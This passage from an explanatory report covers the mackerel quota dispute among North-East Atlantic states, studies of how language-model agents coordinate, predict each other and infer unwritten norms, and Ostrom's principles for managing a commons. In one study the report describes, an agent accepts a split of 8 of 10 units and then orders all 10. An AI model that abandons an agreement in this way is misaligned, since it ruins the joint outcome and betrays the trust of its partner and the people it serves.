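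The earlier agreement did not keep everyone within the limit. From 2000 to 2008, the total catch exceeded the agreed figure every year, by between 10% and 39%, although that figure left out some fishing in international waters. But the parties at least had a common limit to exceed. Afterwards, each declared a quota, and the sum repeatedly came to more than ICES advised:

| Year | Advised maximum (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas (tonnes) | Excess |
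|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 81% |
| 2019 | 770,358 | 864,000 | 12% |
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,090,879 | 18% |
| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,199,103 | 41% |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 49% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 52% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 34% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 32% |

Between 2020 and 2023 the advised catch fell by 15%, while the quotas rose by 9%. Actual catches were usually somewhat below the quotas, but still above the advice.

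*Mackerel today's mismanagement tomorrow's collapse*, by the campaign group Seas At Risk, reports that the mackerel spawning stock fell from 13 million tonnes in 2014 to 3 million in 2025. The group blames overfishing combined with climate change, so the dispute over shares can't explain the whole decline.

### Rival principles for sharing mackerel

The parties argue over principles such as past catches and where the fish live, rather than over the utilitarian and egalitarian rules by name. These principles lead to the same problem, because each is defensible and favours different countries.

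Past catches give very different answers depending on which years count. The table compares each party's average share of the total catch in two periods, worked out from ICES figures, with the shares that four of the parties recognised in their deal of December 2025:

| Party | Share of catch, 2001–2005 | Share of catch, 2020–2024 | Share in the 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 32.3% | 20.6% | 25.36% |
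| Norway | 23.7% | 24.2% | 28.24% |
| Faroe Islands | 2.4% | 10.9% | 13.35% |
| Iceland | under 0.1% | 12.6% | 12.50% |
| Russia | 6.4% | 11.0% | not a party |
| European Union | incomplete figures | 18.1% | not a party |

The United Kingdom would do best if only the early 2000s counted, and Iceland would get almost nothing. Recent years are better for Iceland and the Faroe Islands, but those years include catches made under the quotas that exceeded scientific advice. A rule based on them gives countries a reason to overfish before the next negotiation. The EU fishing industry makes a similar complaint in Europêche's *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025).

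Another principle is zonal attachment, which gives each party a share based on how much of the stock lives in its waters. Scottish fishermen and processors want a long-term deal based largely on this principle, according to The Skipper's *Scottish Mackerel Fishermen & Processors Slam Catch Advice For 2026*.

Zonal attachment avoids rewarding past overfishing, but fish move between zones. ICES's northern areas, which include the Norwegian Sea and the waters around Iceland, supplied about 10% of the catch in 2006, 61% in 2021 and 39% in 2024. These figures are only a rough guide to where the fish were, because catches also depend on where governments let boats fish. The four parties agreed to update a report on the stock's distribution every year, but better data can't settle whether distribution should decide the shares.

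If each government gave its AI system one of these principles and the same data, the systems would probably make much the same incompatible claims.

### Trading quota for access

The four parties that reached a deal traded more than one thing. The UK government's record of the deal lists the shares in the table above and a second set, which shows what each party can catch after bilateral transfers and other adjustments. Norway gave up 1.84 percentage points, Iceland 2 and the Faroe Islands 1.35. The United Kingdom gained all 5.19, or about 15,500 tonnes in 2026.

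FiskerForum reports that the wider agreement lets Norway keep catching much of its mackerel in UK waters. Norway and the UK could therefore disagree about the value of quota relative to access to fishing grounds and still both gain from the exchange. FiskerForum also reports that the deal built on a 2024 agreement between Norway, the UK and the Faroe Islands, with some shares adjusted to include Iceland.

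This gradual approach disadvantages those left outside. The four parties caught 68.3% of the mackerel from 2020 to 2024 but gave themselves 79.45% of the 2026 total. The EU industry says this leaves too little for the EU, according to World Fishing.

Russia's claim to 22.5% is about twice its recent share of the catch. If the EU and Greenland claimed only what they caught from 2020 to 2024, all the claims would add up to about 122% of the four-party total.

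### The position in 2026

For 2026 the governments disagreed about the total catch as well as the shares. The EU wanted to follow ICES's advice of 174,357 tonnes, but most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission rejected this limit, as WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reports. According to EU Reporter, the European Commission then objected that the four-party total was 72% above the advice and that the four had not consulted the EU.

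Seas At Risk says the EU provisionally applied the advised limit while it negotiated. After the other parties had moved towards a higher total, EU ministers also set quotas above the advice. A party that holds back during talks risks the same loss as a flexible system dealing with an inflexible one, because the others can take what it leaves.

Talks on a comprehensive sharing deal resumed on 5 and 6 March 2026, with the EU as chair. According to the European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026), they made no progress, even though several parties had promised beforehand to be flexible. The Commission represents one side, so the other parties might well describe the meeting differently.

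They also disagree about who is overfishing. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission's measures in August targeted Russia. But Inside Climate News' *Europe Opens a New Front in the Mackerel Wars* accuses European nations of using Russia's isolation to justify their own overfishing.

The parties have found it easier to cooperate on how to set the total. In June 2026 Greenland joined the four in asking ICES to test rules that would rebuild the stock while always allowing some fishing, according to ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026). The EU did not join the request. ICES said the work would not change its main advice, because the request did not come from everyone who manages the stock.

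Sørensen reports in *Biologer anbefaler et væsentligt større makrelfiskeri i 2027* (2026) that scientists estimate the fleets caught about 400,000 tonnes in 2026. That is a third more than the four-party total and 2.3 times the original advice. Even so, ICES now puts the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the danger limit. The head of a Scottish industry group told Strong that the improvement vindicated the four parties' total. The new estimate alone can't show that, because the stock might have grown more if the fleets had caught less.

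A larger stock does not resolve the disagreement over shares. If the parties adopted ICES's advice for 2027 as their total and claimed the same percentages as in 2026, the four and Russia would together exceed that total by almost 7,000 tonnes, even if the EU and Greenland caught nothing.

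## When systems misread or mispredict one another

Two systems can overdraw a lake even if they would both accept the same division of the catch. Suppose Systems E and F share the full lake, which yields 50 tons a month, and each is content with 25 tons. Three kinds of error could still cause trouble:

- They may misunderstand each other's messages. They agree on "25 tons each", but E counts only the fish it lands. It also throws 5 tons back dead, so together they take 55 tons.
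- E may mispredict what F will do. F took 15 tons a month while some of its boats were under repair, and E expects the same again. E takes the other 35 tons, but F's boats are back at work and catch 25, which makes 60.
- E may fail to infer a norm. The older fleets all stay out of the northern bay, though nobody has written this down. E sees an empty bay, sends its boats in and receives a penalty it did not expect.

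A shared definition of "catch" would prevent the misunderstanding, but it would not improve E's forecast or tell E about the bay.

### Dividing a pool by conversation

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tests how well models can agree on a division of resources by talking. Pairs of agents shared a pool of materials such as wood, stone and gold, and each agent had private projects that needed particular mixtures. For example, three units of wood and two of stone might earn 50 points. Each agent could send up to five messages, and then both bought materials without seeing the other's order. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any material, neither earned anything that round.

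Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, both with copies of themselves and with each other.

The researchers used a compatibility ratio, M / (V₁ + V₂), to measure how far the agents' goals clashed. M is the most the two agents can earn together, and V₁ and V₂ are the most each could earn if the other bought nothing. A ratio of 1 means both can get their best result at once. Two fleets on the lake have a ratio of 0.5, because either could catch 50 tons alone, but together they can catch only 50. In the example where A's cannery could handle at most 30 tons, the ratio is 80 / (60 + 50), or about 0.73.

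Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when shown both agents' projects, so the failures came from the interaction rather than from an inability to do the calculations.

Communication helped a great deal. In the table, joint efficiency is a pair's earnings as a share of the maximum possible.

| Compatibility ratio | Joint efficiency without talk | Joint efficiency with talk | Rounds free of overdraw without talk | Rounds free of overdraw with talk |
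|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Even agents with fully compatible goals needed to talk, because several plans could suit them both and some combinations of those plans exceeded the supply. The agents that could not talk were always paired with a copy of their own model, so the table doesn't show how much talking helps when the models differ.

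With talk, many rounds still fell short of the best result. Yao and colleagues describe four reasons:

- The agents lacked a shared history. When one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds, pairs found the best joint result less often, by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT. Claude was an exception and did slightly better.
- They stuck to an early proposal. When a division had worked but a better one was available, they repeated it exactly 29.2% of the time.
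- They split a material equally even though their projects needed different amounts. In 6.1% of rounds, an equal split went with a result below the best.
- They lost track of what they had agreed. In one game, an agent proposed to take 8 of the 10 units of wood, and its partner accepted. When the time came to buy, the agent worked out its order afresh and asked for all 10, which could have earned it 18 points instead of 9. The partner ordered its 2 units as agreed, so both earned nothing.

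A clearer case of misunderstanding arose when two agents each had a private "project C". One insisted that project C needed stone, and the other that it needed gold. Each was right about its own project, but they never worked out that they were using the same name for different projects.

In another 120 games, GPT and Qwen could see each other's projects from the start. A language model that labelled the transcripts found mismatched assumptions in 1.0% of these rounds, compared with 37.5% in the earlier games, but abandoned agreements were about as common as before, at 13.8% of rounds compared with 14.8%. The labels are approximate, since they agreed only moderately with those of people who checked 40 rounds. Still, the results suggest that two ministries could clear up most misunderstandings by publishing what each needs, but that this would not make their systems keep their agreements.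 Yao and colleagues do not establish how many of the abandoned agreements were deliberate rather than lapses.

### Pairs of different models

One might expect unlike models to misunderstand each other more than copies do. When goals clashed most, Yao and colleagues found the reverse:

| Pair, at a compatibility ratio of 0.5 | Rounds with overdraw | Joint efficiency | Rounds with the best joint result |
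|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and GPT | 22.7% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude and Claude | 30.0% | 63.7% | 27.5% |
| Qwen and Qwen | 38.8% | 56.8% | 32.5% |
| Claude and GPT | 10.6% | 79.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT and Qwen | 16.9% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen and Claude | 29.4% | 63.8% | 21.9% |

Each mixed pair earned at least as much as the better of the two same-model pairs, and overdrew less often. The mixed pairs gained by avoiding ruined rounds, since none of them found the best joint result as often as the better same-model pair did.

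The advantage also shrank as goals became more compatible. At ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, Claude and GPT still did better together than either did with a copy of itself. Each pair that included Qwen did worse than Qwen's partner did with a copy of itself.

This is encouraging for governments that buy from different developers, because it suggests that using different models need not cause overdraw. It is weaker evidence about differently aligned systems, because every agent had the same kind of goal and none served a principal with its own idea of fairness.

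The pool also refilled after every overdraw, while a fish stock may not. If Claude and GPT together had a 10.6% chance of overdrawing the lake each month, independent of other months, they would have only about a 26% chance of getting through a year without an overdraw.

### Playing well without predicting well

When systems can't communicate, or don't trust the messages they receive, they have to predict each other. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found that a system can get good results without predicting others well, so a ministry could be wrong to infer this ability from results alone.

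The researchers had models play repeated hide-and-seek, with two choices per round, against programs with known rules. The seeker gains a point for making the same choice as the hider and loses one otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Because the programs' rules were known, the researchers could look up at every step how likely the opponent was to make each choice and what it predicted the model would do.

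In one test, GPT-5.4 made 54 decisions based on recorded games. It chose the best move 36 times when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and 52 times when the researchers supplied the true figure. GPT-5.4 could use the true figure well but was poor at working it out from the game history. In a separate set of games, its estimates of the opponent's expectations were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

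A seeker can win at hide-and-seek with a poor forecast because it only needs to know which side the hider is more likely to choose. It will look left whether it puts the chance of left at 51% or 90%. On the lake, the size of the error matters. If E catches whatever it expects F to leave, each ton by which it underestimates F's catch adds a ton of overdraw.

Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict its opponents' moves. Its forecasts improved, but mostly when it was given the opponent's type and settings. Without those details, its error more than quadrupled. Further training with the details left out of half the examples cut that error by about a third, but predictions of the simplest kind of opponent got worse.

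Hide-and-seek is an unusually hard case because each player gains by being unpredictable. Neighbours on a commons, however, often gain if others can predict them, so they have a reason to announce their plans.

### What seems obvious to a model

People often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. For example, two ministries with no agreement might both choose an equal split because each expects the other to find it obvious.

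In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than 20 models treat the same choices as obvious, using questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main version, each player chooses one option from a short list and wins only if their partner chooses the same one.

The models often matched or beat people, but they had trouble when the obvious answer depended on culture or everyday priorities. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People overwhelmingly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. On a scale where random choice scores about 1 and complete agreement scores 5, people scored 4.33 and the models 2.71. Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing what someone else would choose mostly said 2000,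 but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime on the list.

The researchers had told the models in the prompt that their partner was another language model, so the models had no particular reason to answer like people in Nottingham. When the researchers told them that both players came from Nottingham, agreement rose. On a question about times of the week, the models then chose Saturday night almost every time, as people had. Asking the models to reason more did not reliably help, and sometimes they argued elaborately for choosing the first option on the list.

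People and models also coordinated poorly with each other. When Aharon and colleagues combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, agreement was lower than among people alone, by 0.54 points in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. A human negotiator and a neighbour's AI system might therefore each consider a different division obvious and wait for the other to accept it.

Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families. This need not conflict with the success of Yao and colleagues' mixed pairs, because the two games reward different things. Aharon and colleagues' players win by making the same choice, while Yao and colleagues' players often do best by buying different materials, and two copies of a model may well choose the same one. Systems managing a commons need both skills, because they have to agree on a rule and then take different shares under it.

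### Two countries' rules of the road

The clearest example of models tuned to national norms is a driving case study in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people checked them.

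The researchers then put both models in the same traffic scenes, which GPT-4 Vision described to them, and each model decided what to do. They failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without the special training.

Either convention works if everyone follows it. The models failed because each followed a rule that made sense only if the other driver followed it too. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* shows the same problem when a system moves between countries. In one of the 2026 paper's simulations, a driving system trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, controlled several cars in Boston. One car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. After the system adapted to Boston, the cars kept right and reached their destinations.

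The case study used models that are now old, and it compared the specially trained pair with models that lacked this training. The training itself may have made the models less flexible, so a comparison with two models trained on the same country's rule would show more directly how much of the failure came from the mismatch.

Drivers also have an easier problem than fishing fleets. They all want the ambulance to get through, and neither side of the road gives one driver a lasting advantage, so they have little reason to refuse when told which side to use. But a system that learns its neighbour's rule for dividing fish may still prefer its own.

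### Learning a norm that nobody states

Many norms are unwritten, so a newcomer has to infer them from what others do and what they punish. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this ability.

A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or clothing store, where 5 to 9 other agents already follow a hidden norm. It has errands to complete, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. If any agent breaks the norm, a red cross visible to everyone appears on it. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. The researchers then hold its conclusion fixed and test it in new situations, where the shortest route always breaks the norm.

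Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms so that models could not rely on customs from their training data. Some norms restrict where agents may go, and others govern how they move or form a queue. The category most like a commons covers the allocation of shared resources, including limits on how many agents may use something and rules about which group may take which seats.

The table shows how often models completed their errands without a single violation, in the same layout where they had learned the norm:

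| Type of norm | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
| Procedure | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |

Claude Opus 5 did best overall, but it broke the norm or left an errand unfinished in almost half of the episodes. It completed 95.7% of its goals, so the errands themselves were easy. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than following it. Human participants reached 88.0%, but that counts only the best performance on each norm, so it probably overstates how well a typical person would do.

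### Why other agents' penalties taught so little

The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after another agent received a penalty, and hardly at all when other agents acted without penalty. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep a minimum distance from agents in other groups. Over 56 steps, it saw others make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but it revised this belief only when it received a penalty itself.

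Li and colleagues did not establish the cause, but the task suggests some possibilities. A model that receives a penalty has access to its own goal and the move that came just before. When another agent is penalized, the model has to work out which feature of that agent's move led to the penalty. When there is no penalty, it has to detect the absence and work out which of its beliefs this rules out.

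The models' memory may also have contributed. It held the last 10 steps and a permanent record of violations, so examples of permitted behaviour soon dropped out. But this can't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake, because it saw an average of about three contrary moves per step, so roughly 30 would have been in its memory at any time.

Training did little to help. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on different norms of the same type. Its best score rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others. Larger models might gain more from the same training.

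A system on a commons that learns only from its own penalties has to break each norm to learn it, which could damage the resource or start a feud. A system that also learned from what happens to others could avoid some of this. For example, it could learn from the cap on Russia's mackerel catch what the other members of the fisheries commission would not accept.

Real norms may be harder to infer than those in NormGym, where penalties were public and immediate and the norm never changed. Governments often object months later and may object to several things at once.

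### Confusing norms with habits

Communities often enforce norms without saying so. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joins two other agents to discuss difficult exam questions. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as replacing the word "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they reply "No response", which is the only sanction.

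The newcomer had a reason to learn the norm, because the others' reasoning helped it answer correctly. But models that had only a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn it, even Claude Sonnet, which is much stronger than the small model that otherwise played the newcomer. Results improved when the researchers added a separate step where a model studied the others' messages and edited the newcomer's message to fit.

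At this step, the models often copied more than the norm. Wynn and colleagues gave the other agents personal habits that were unrelated to the norm and carried no penalty. The better a model followed the norm, the more of these habits it tended to copy. In one case, the norm required a single symbol, but the model concluded that every message must also contain a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

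The researchers then gave copying a downside by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the others long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but the models did not become more selective. Accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best at following norms in the earlier tests.

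NormGym gave a more favourable result on this point. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had followed perfectly, after giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. It may have done better because a red cross is clearer than silence, or because it is a stronger model. The researchers had also chosen norms on which it already did well.

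Suppose the older fleets on the lake avoid the northern bay because of a norm, and one of them also stays in port every Friday because its crew prefers to. If E copies both practices, it loses a day's fishing each week for no benefit to the stock. If it ignores both, the others may treat its trips to the bay as defection.

### Testing unlike systems together

Self-play can hide all of these errors, just as it hid the clash between Systems A and B. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains why testing a system in isolation works in some games but not in others. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so designers can perfect it without involving other systems. They can't do the same for cooperation, which offers no such guarantee.

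*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player can misread the other's signal. The first player sees either a cat or a dog, and the second has to guess which. The first can switch on a light as a free signal, but the two have not agreed what it means. Together they gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall, which lets the second see the animal and guarantees them a net gain of 5.

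Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 took the light to mean "dog". When the two models played together, each justified its own reading as the natural one, and they guessed wrong.

The language of the instructions can matter too. Some models wrote programs that matched animals to signals in alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat), so the same method can produce opposite signals. Translating the whole game into German also changed some models' choices, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Two ministries should therefore test their systems in the languages each will use.

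Suppose E and F overdraw a simulated lake in cross-play. The overdraw alone doesn't reveal which error caused it. The ministries could find out by supplying one piece of missing information and running the test again. Earlier experiments used the same approach:

| Suspected error | Information to supply | Result in an earlier experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood message | Each side's needs and definitions | Rounds with mismatched assumptions fell from 37.5% to 1.0% (Yao and colleagues) |
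| Mispredicted action | What the other side expects or plans to do | Best choices rose from 66.7% to 96.3% (Xie and colleagues) |
| Failure to infer a norm | The norm in writing | Episodes without failure rose from 44.0% to 90.7% (Li and colleagues) |

The ministries could also have each system record, before it fishes, what it thinks they agreed and how much it expects the other to catch. If E writes "25 tons landed" and F writes "25 tons caught", they have misunderstood each other. If their records of the agreement match but E's forecast is 10 tons too low, E has mispredicted F. To test how well each system infers norms, the ministries could place it among simulated fleets that follow an unwritten rule and also have a few harmless habits. If the systems still overfish when they have all the information, the more likely causes are a broken agreement or different ideas of a fair share.

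Each ministry could run its own system and exchange only messages and catches through the simulated lake, so neither would have to hand its system over. They would need to repeat the test after every major update, because newer models don't always coordinate better. In the animal game, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to remove the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2 did.

Hayler and colleagues also tried a remedy that independent developers could agree on in advance. They told models to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal whose meaning could just as easily be reversed. In the animal game, the models then consistently removed the wall and took the safe 5 points. The instruction reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

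But the instruction made the models too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention through play. They kept taking the safe option and never learned to do better. Two fishing systems with a similar instruction might each leave a wide margin for the other's mistakes, so a cross-play test should count the fish they could safely have caught but didn't, as well as any overdraw.

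## Rules that sustain a commons, among people and among AI agents

Clear messages and good forecasts don't stop a system from overfishing if overfishing pays. Communities that share a fishery or a canal deal with this through rules, someone to watch, and a cost for breaking the rules. In 1990 Elinor Ostrom compared commons that had lasted for a long time. Their rules differed too much to yield a model rulebook, but she identified eight principles behind them:

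1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what users get is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the users and the resource, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Sanctions are graduated, so they start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.
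6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups govern themselves within bigger ones.

The principles work mainly by reducing uncertainty. A fleet that is willing to keep to 10 tons a month if the others do the same needs some assurance that they will.

### Evidence from 77 cases

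Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that came out after Ostrom's book. The studies yielded 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. For each case the researchers recorded whether management had succeeded over the long term and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles in two, which makes eleven rows:

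| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
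| Monitors answer to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The totals vary because most cases lacked information on some of the principles. For each principle, success was more common when it was present than when it was absent. The link was strongest for monitors who answer to the users and weakest for nested layers. Chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one for nested layers about 6.5% of the time.

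These are associations, and cause can run the other way. One study of Indian forests found them in better condition where villagers had hired a guard for more months of the year. Another, of 95 forests, found guards mostly where the forest was in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards once they see the trees disappearing.

Cox and colleagues scored each study's support for the principles from 1 to 5. Detailed case studies averaged 3.85, and the nine studies that argued mainly from theory averaged 2.33. Several critics thought the principles omitted factors such as trust, market pressure and the biology of the resource. Cox and colleagues accept this criticism and treat the principles as raising the odds of success rather than guaranteeing it.

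### Users who differ in wealth, custom and need

Unequal users can still cooperate if the rules take account of their inequality. In the Andean irrigation system of Huaynacotas, every farmer has to help maintain the canals, but the amount of work depends on how much land the farmer irrigates. Members of the acequias, community irrigation canals in northern New Mexico, divide water by landholding when there is plenty. In a drought, they change the rule so that every member gets enough to survive.

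Two systems with different ideas of fairness could make a similar bargain. System A's principal wants equal shares, and System B's principal wants 70% because of its past catches. The systems might agree to use B's rule when the lake is full, giving B 35 tons and A 15, and A's rule when the stock falls to 40 tons, giving each 10. Neither principal would have to concede that the other is right about fairness.

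Different groups can also share land without fixed borders. In the African Sahel, some herding groups have overlapping territories and negotiate access to the shared zones when needed. Similarly, in Otten and colleagues' experiment, groups that disagreed about fair contributions gave as much as groups that agreed.

Some differences have done damage. The municipality of Dhulikhel in Nepal banned all harvesting in a forest where custom had allowed villagers to gather leaf litter and fallen twigs. Few people obeyed, and the forest came under heavy pressure. At Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began competing with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and four people were shot in the violence that followed in 1999.

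Users also differ in how much they need the resource. A survey of 48 irrigation communities in south India found less cooperation where people had closer ties to towns and markets. If a canal fails, a farmer with a job in town loses less than a neighbour who has only the farm. Similarly, if a fish stock collapses, a state that can easily import fish loses less than a neighbour whose coastal towns depend on the stock.

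Cox and colleagues did not count how often each kind of difference accompanied success or failure, so these cases show only that both outcomes occur.

### When the users are states

Most villages in these studies had a government above them. The acequias have long taken disputes between communities to outside courts, and some of their water-sharing agreements come from territorial court rulings more than a century old. The national government stepped in at Chilika, though without lasting success.

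States have no such authority above them. They can set up a tribunal by treaty, but it can bind only those that accept it. This weakens three of the principles in particular. States can't easily exclude another state from international waters, sanctions depend on other states being willing to impose them, and the losing side of a dispute may refuse to recognise the forum. But states have the right to organise almost automatically, because no higher government can forbid them to make rules together.

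The mackerel parties already meet several of the principles. For example, they have a shared scientific adviser and a fisheries commission. They have not agreed on who is entitled to how much.

Cox and colleagues think that proportional benefits, dispute settlement, participation in rule-making and nested layers could plausibly work above the community level. But they analysed no large systems, and some scholars they cite doubt that lessons from villages apply at larger scales. One objection is that Ostrom's successful groups were communities whose members were all vulnerable to one another. That may be less true of five states than of five villages on a lake, because some of the states could do without the fish.

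### Watching the users

Monitoring takes the least effort when it is a by-product of ordinary work. Farmers in one Peruvian system irrigate one block of fields completely before moving to the next. This saves water and lets everyone see whose turn it is and who is taking too much.

Where communities hire guards, it matters who pays them. Villagers around Jylachitti Forest in Nepal paid two guards from household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not supervise them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

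Users also need to know the state of the resource. Another study covered four American oyster fisheries, and the two that carried out stock assessments appeared more sustainable. Cox and colleagues therefore recommend separate principles for monitoring users and monitoring the resource.

The lake example shows how a modest sanction can work. Suppose one of the five fleets takes 15 tons from the full lake instead of 10, so the lake starts the next month with 90 tons. If the offender then stays in port while the others take their usual combined 40 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. The offender gains 5 tons in the first month and loses 10 in the second, while the other fleets lose nothing.

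The sanction deters cheating only if the others usually notice it. If they catch half of all offences, a fleet that cheats gains 5 tons and can expect to lose 5, so it breaks even, apart from any harm to its own later catches. If they catch only a quarter, the penalty has to exceed 20 tons to deter cheating.

Starting with a small penalty also limits the harm when an offence is really a mistake. If a system has only misunderstood what counts as catch, a light first penalty would reveal the error without setting off a cycle of retaliation.

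A scale of penalties achieves little unless it is enforced. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated sanctions for their forests, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Some communities manage with few sanctions. In Nkayi District, Zimbabwe, for example, people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus on water.

### Punishment in 16 cities

People sometimes punish someone other than the rule-breaker. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the same public goods game (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). In groups of four, each member received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute to a shared pool, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member. Each member earned 32 tokens if everyone gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything.

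The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then anonymously pay one token to take three from another member.

Average contributions across the cities ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens when punishment was not allowed, and from about 6 to 18 when it was. Allowing punishment therefore produced near-complete cooperation in some cities and little in others.

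The willingness to punish free-riders explains only part of this, because it differed little between cities. Antisocial punishment, which the researchers define as punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more, varied a great deal. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham but common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, people punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. The equivalent in a fishery would be a fleet that penalises a neighbour for catching less than it does.

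Revenge seems to be one reason. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round tended to punish more high contributors in the next, probably because they suspected those contributors of having punished them. This effect was clear in seven cities and weaker or absent in the rest.

Antisocial punishment also made ordinary punishment less effective, because players who expect to be penalized for giving more have little reason to do so. In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors raised their contributions less after being punished (a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering).

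Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. A split between democracies and authoritarian states fits the results less well. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but it also describes China as a strong exception. Chengdu had less antisocial punishment than Zurich, Bonn or Copenhagen.

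The result shows that a sanction that works in one society may fail in another, so people drafting a fisheries treaty would be unwise to expect penalties that work among Swiss students, for example, to work everywhere. But the players were all students, and groups from one or two cities can't represent a country. The result also doesn't show that an AI system tuned for one of these countries would punish as its students did.

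### Punishment among language models

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older Alibaba model, play Herrmann and colleagues' game. Size is measured in billions (B) of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
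|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | Little difference |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | High contributors |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | Little difference |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | High contributors |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | High contributors |
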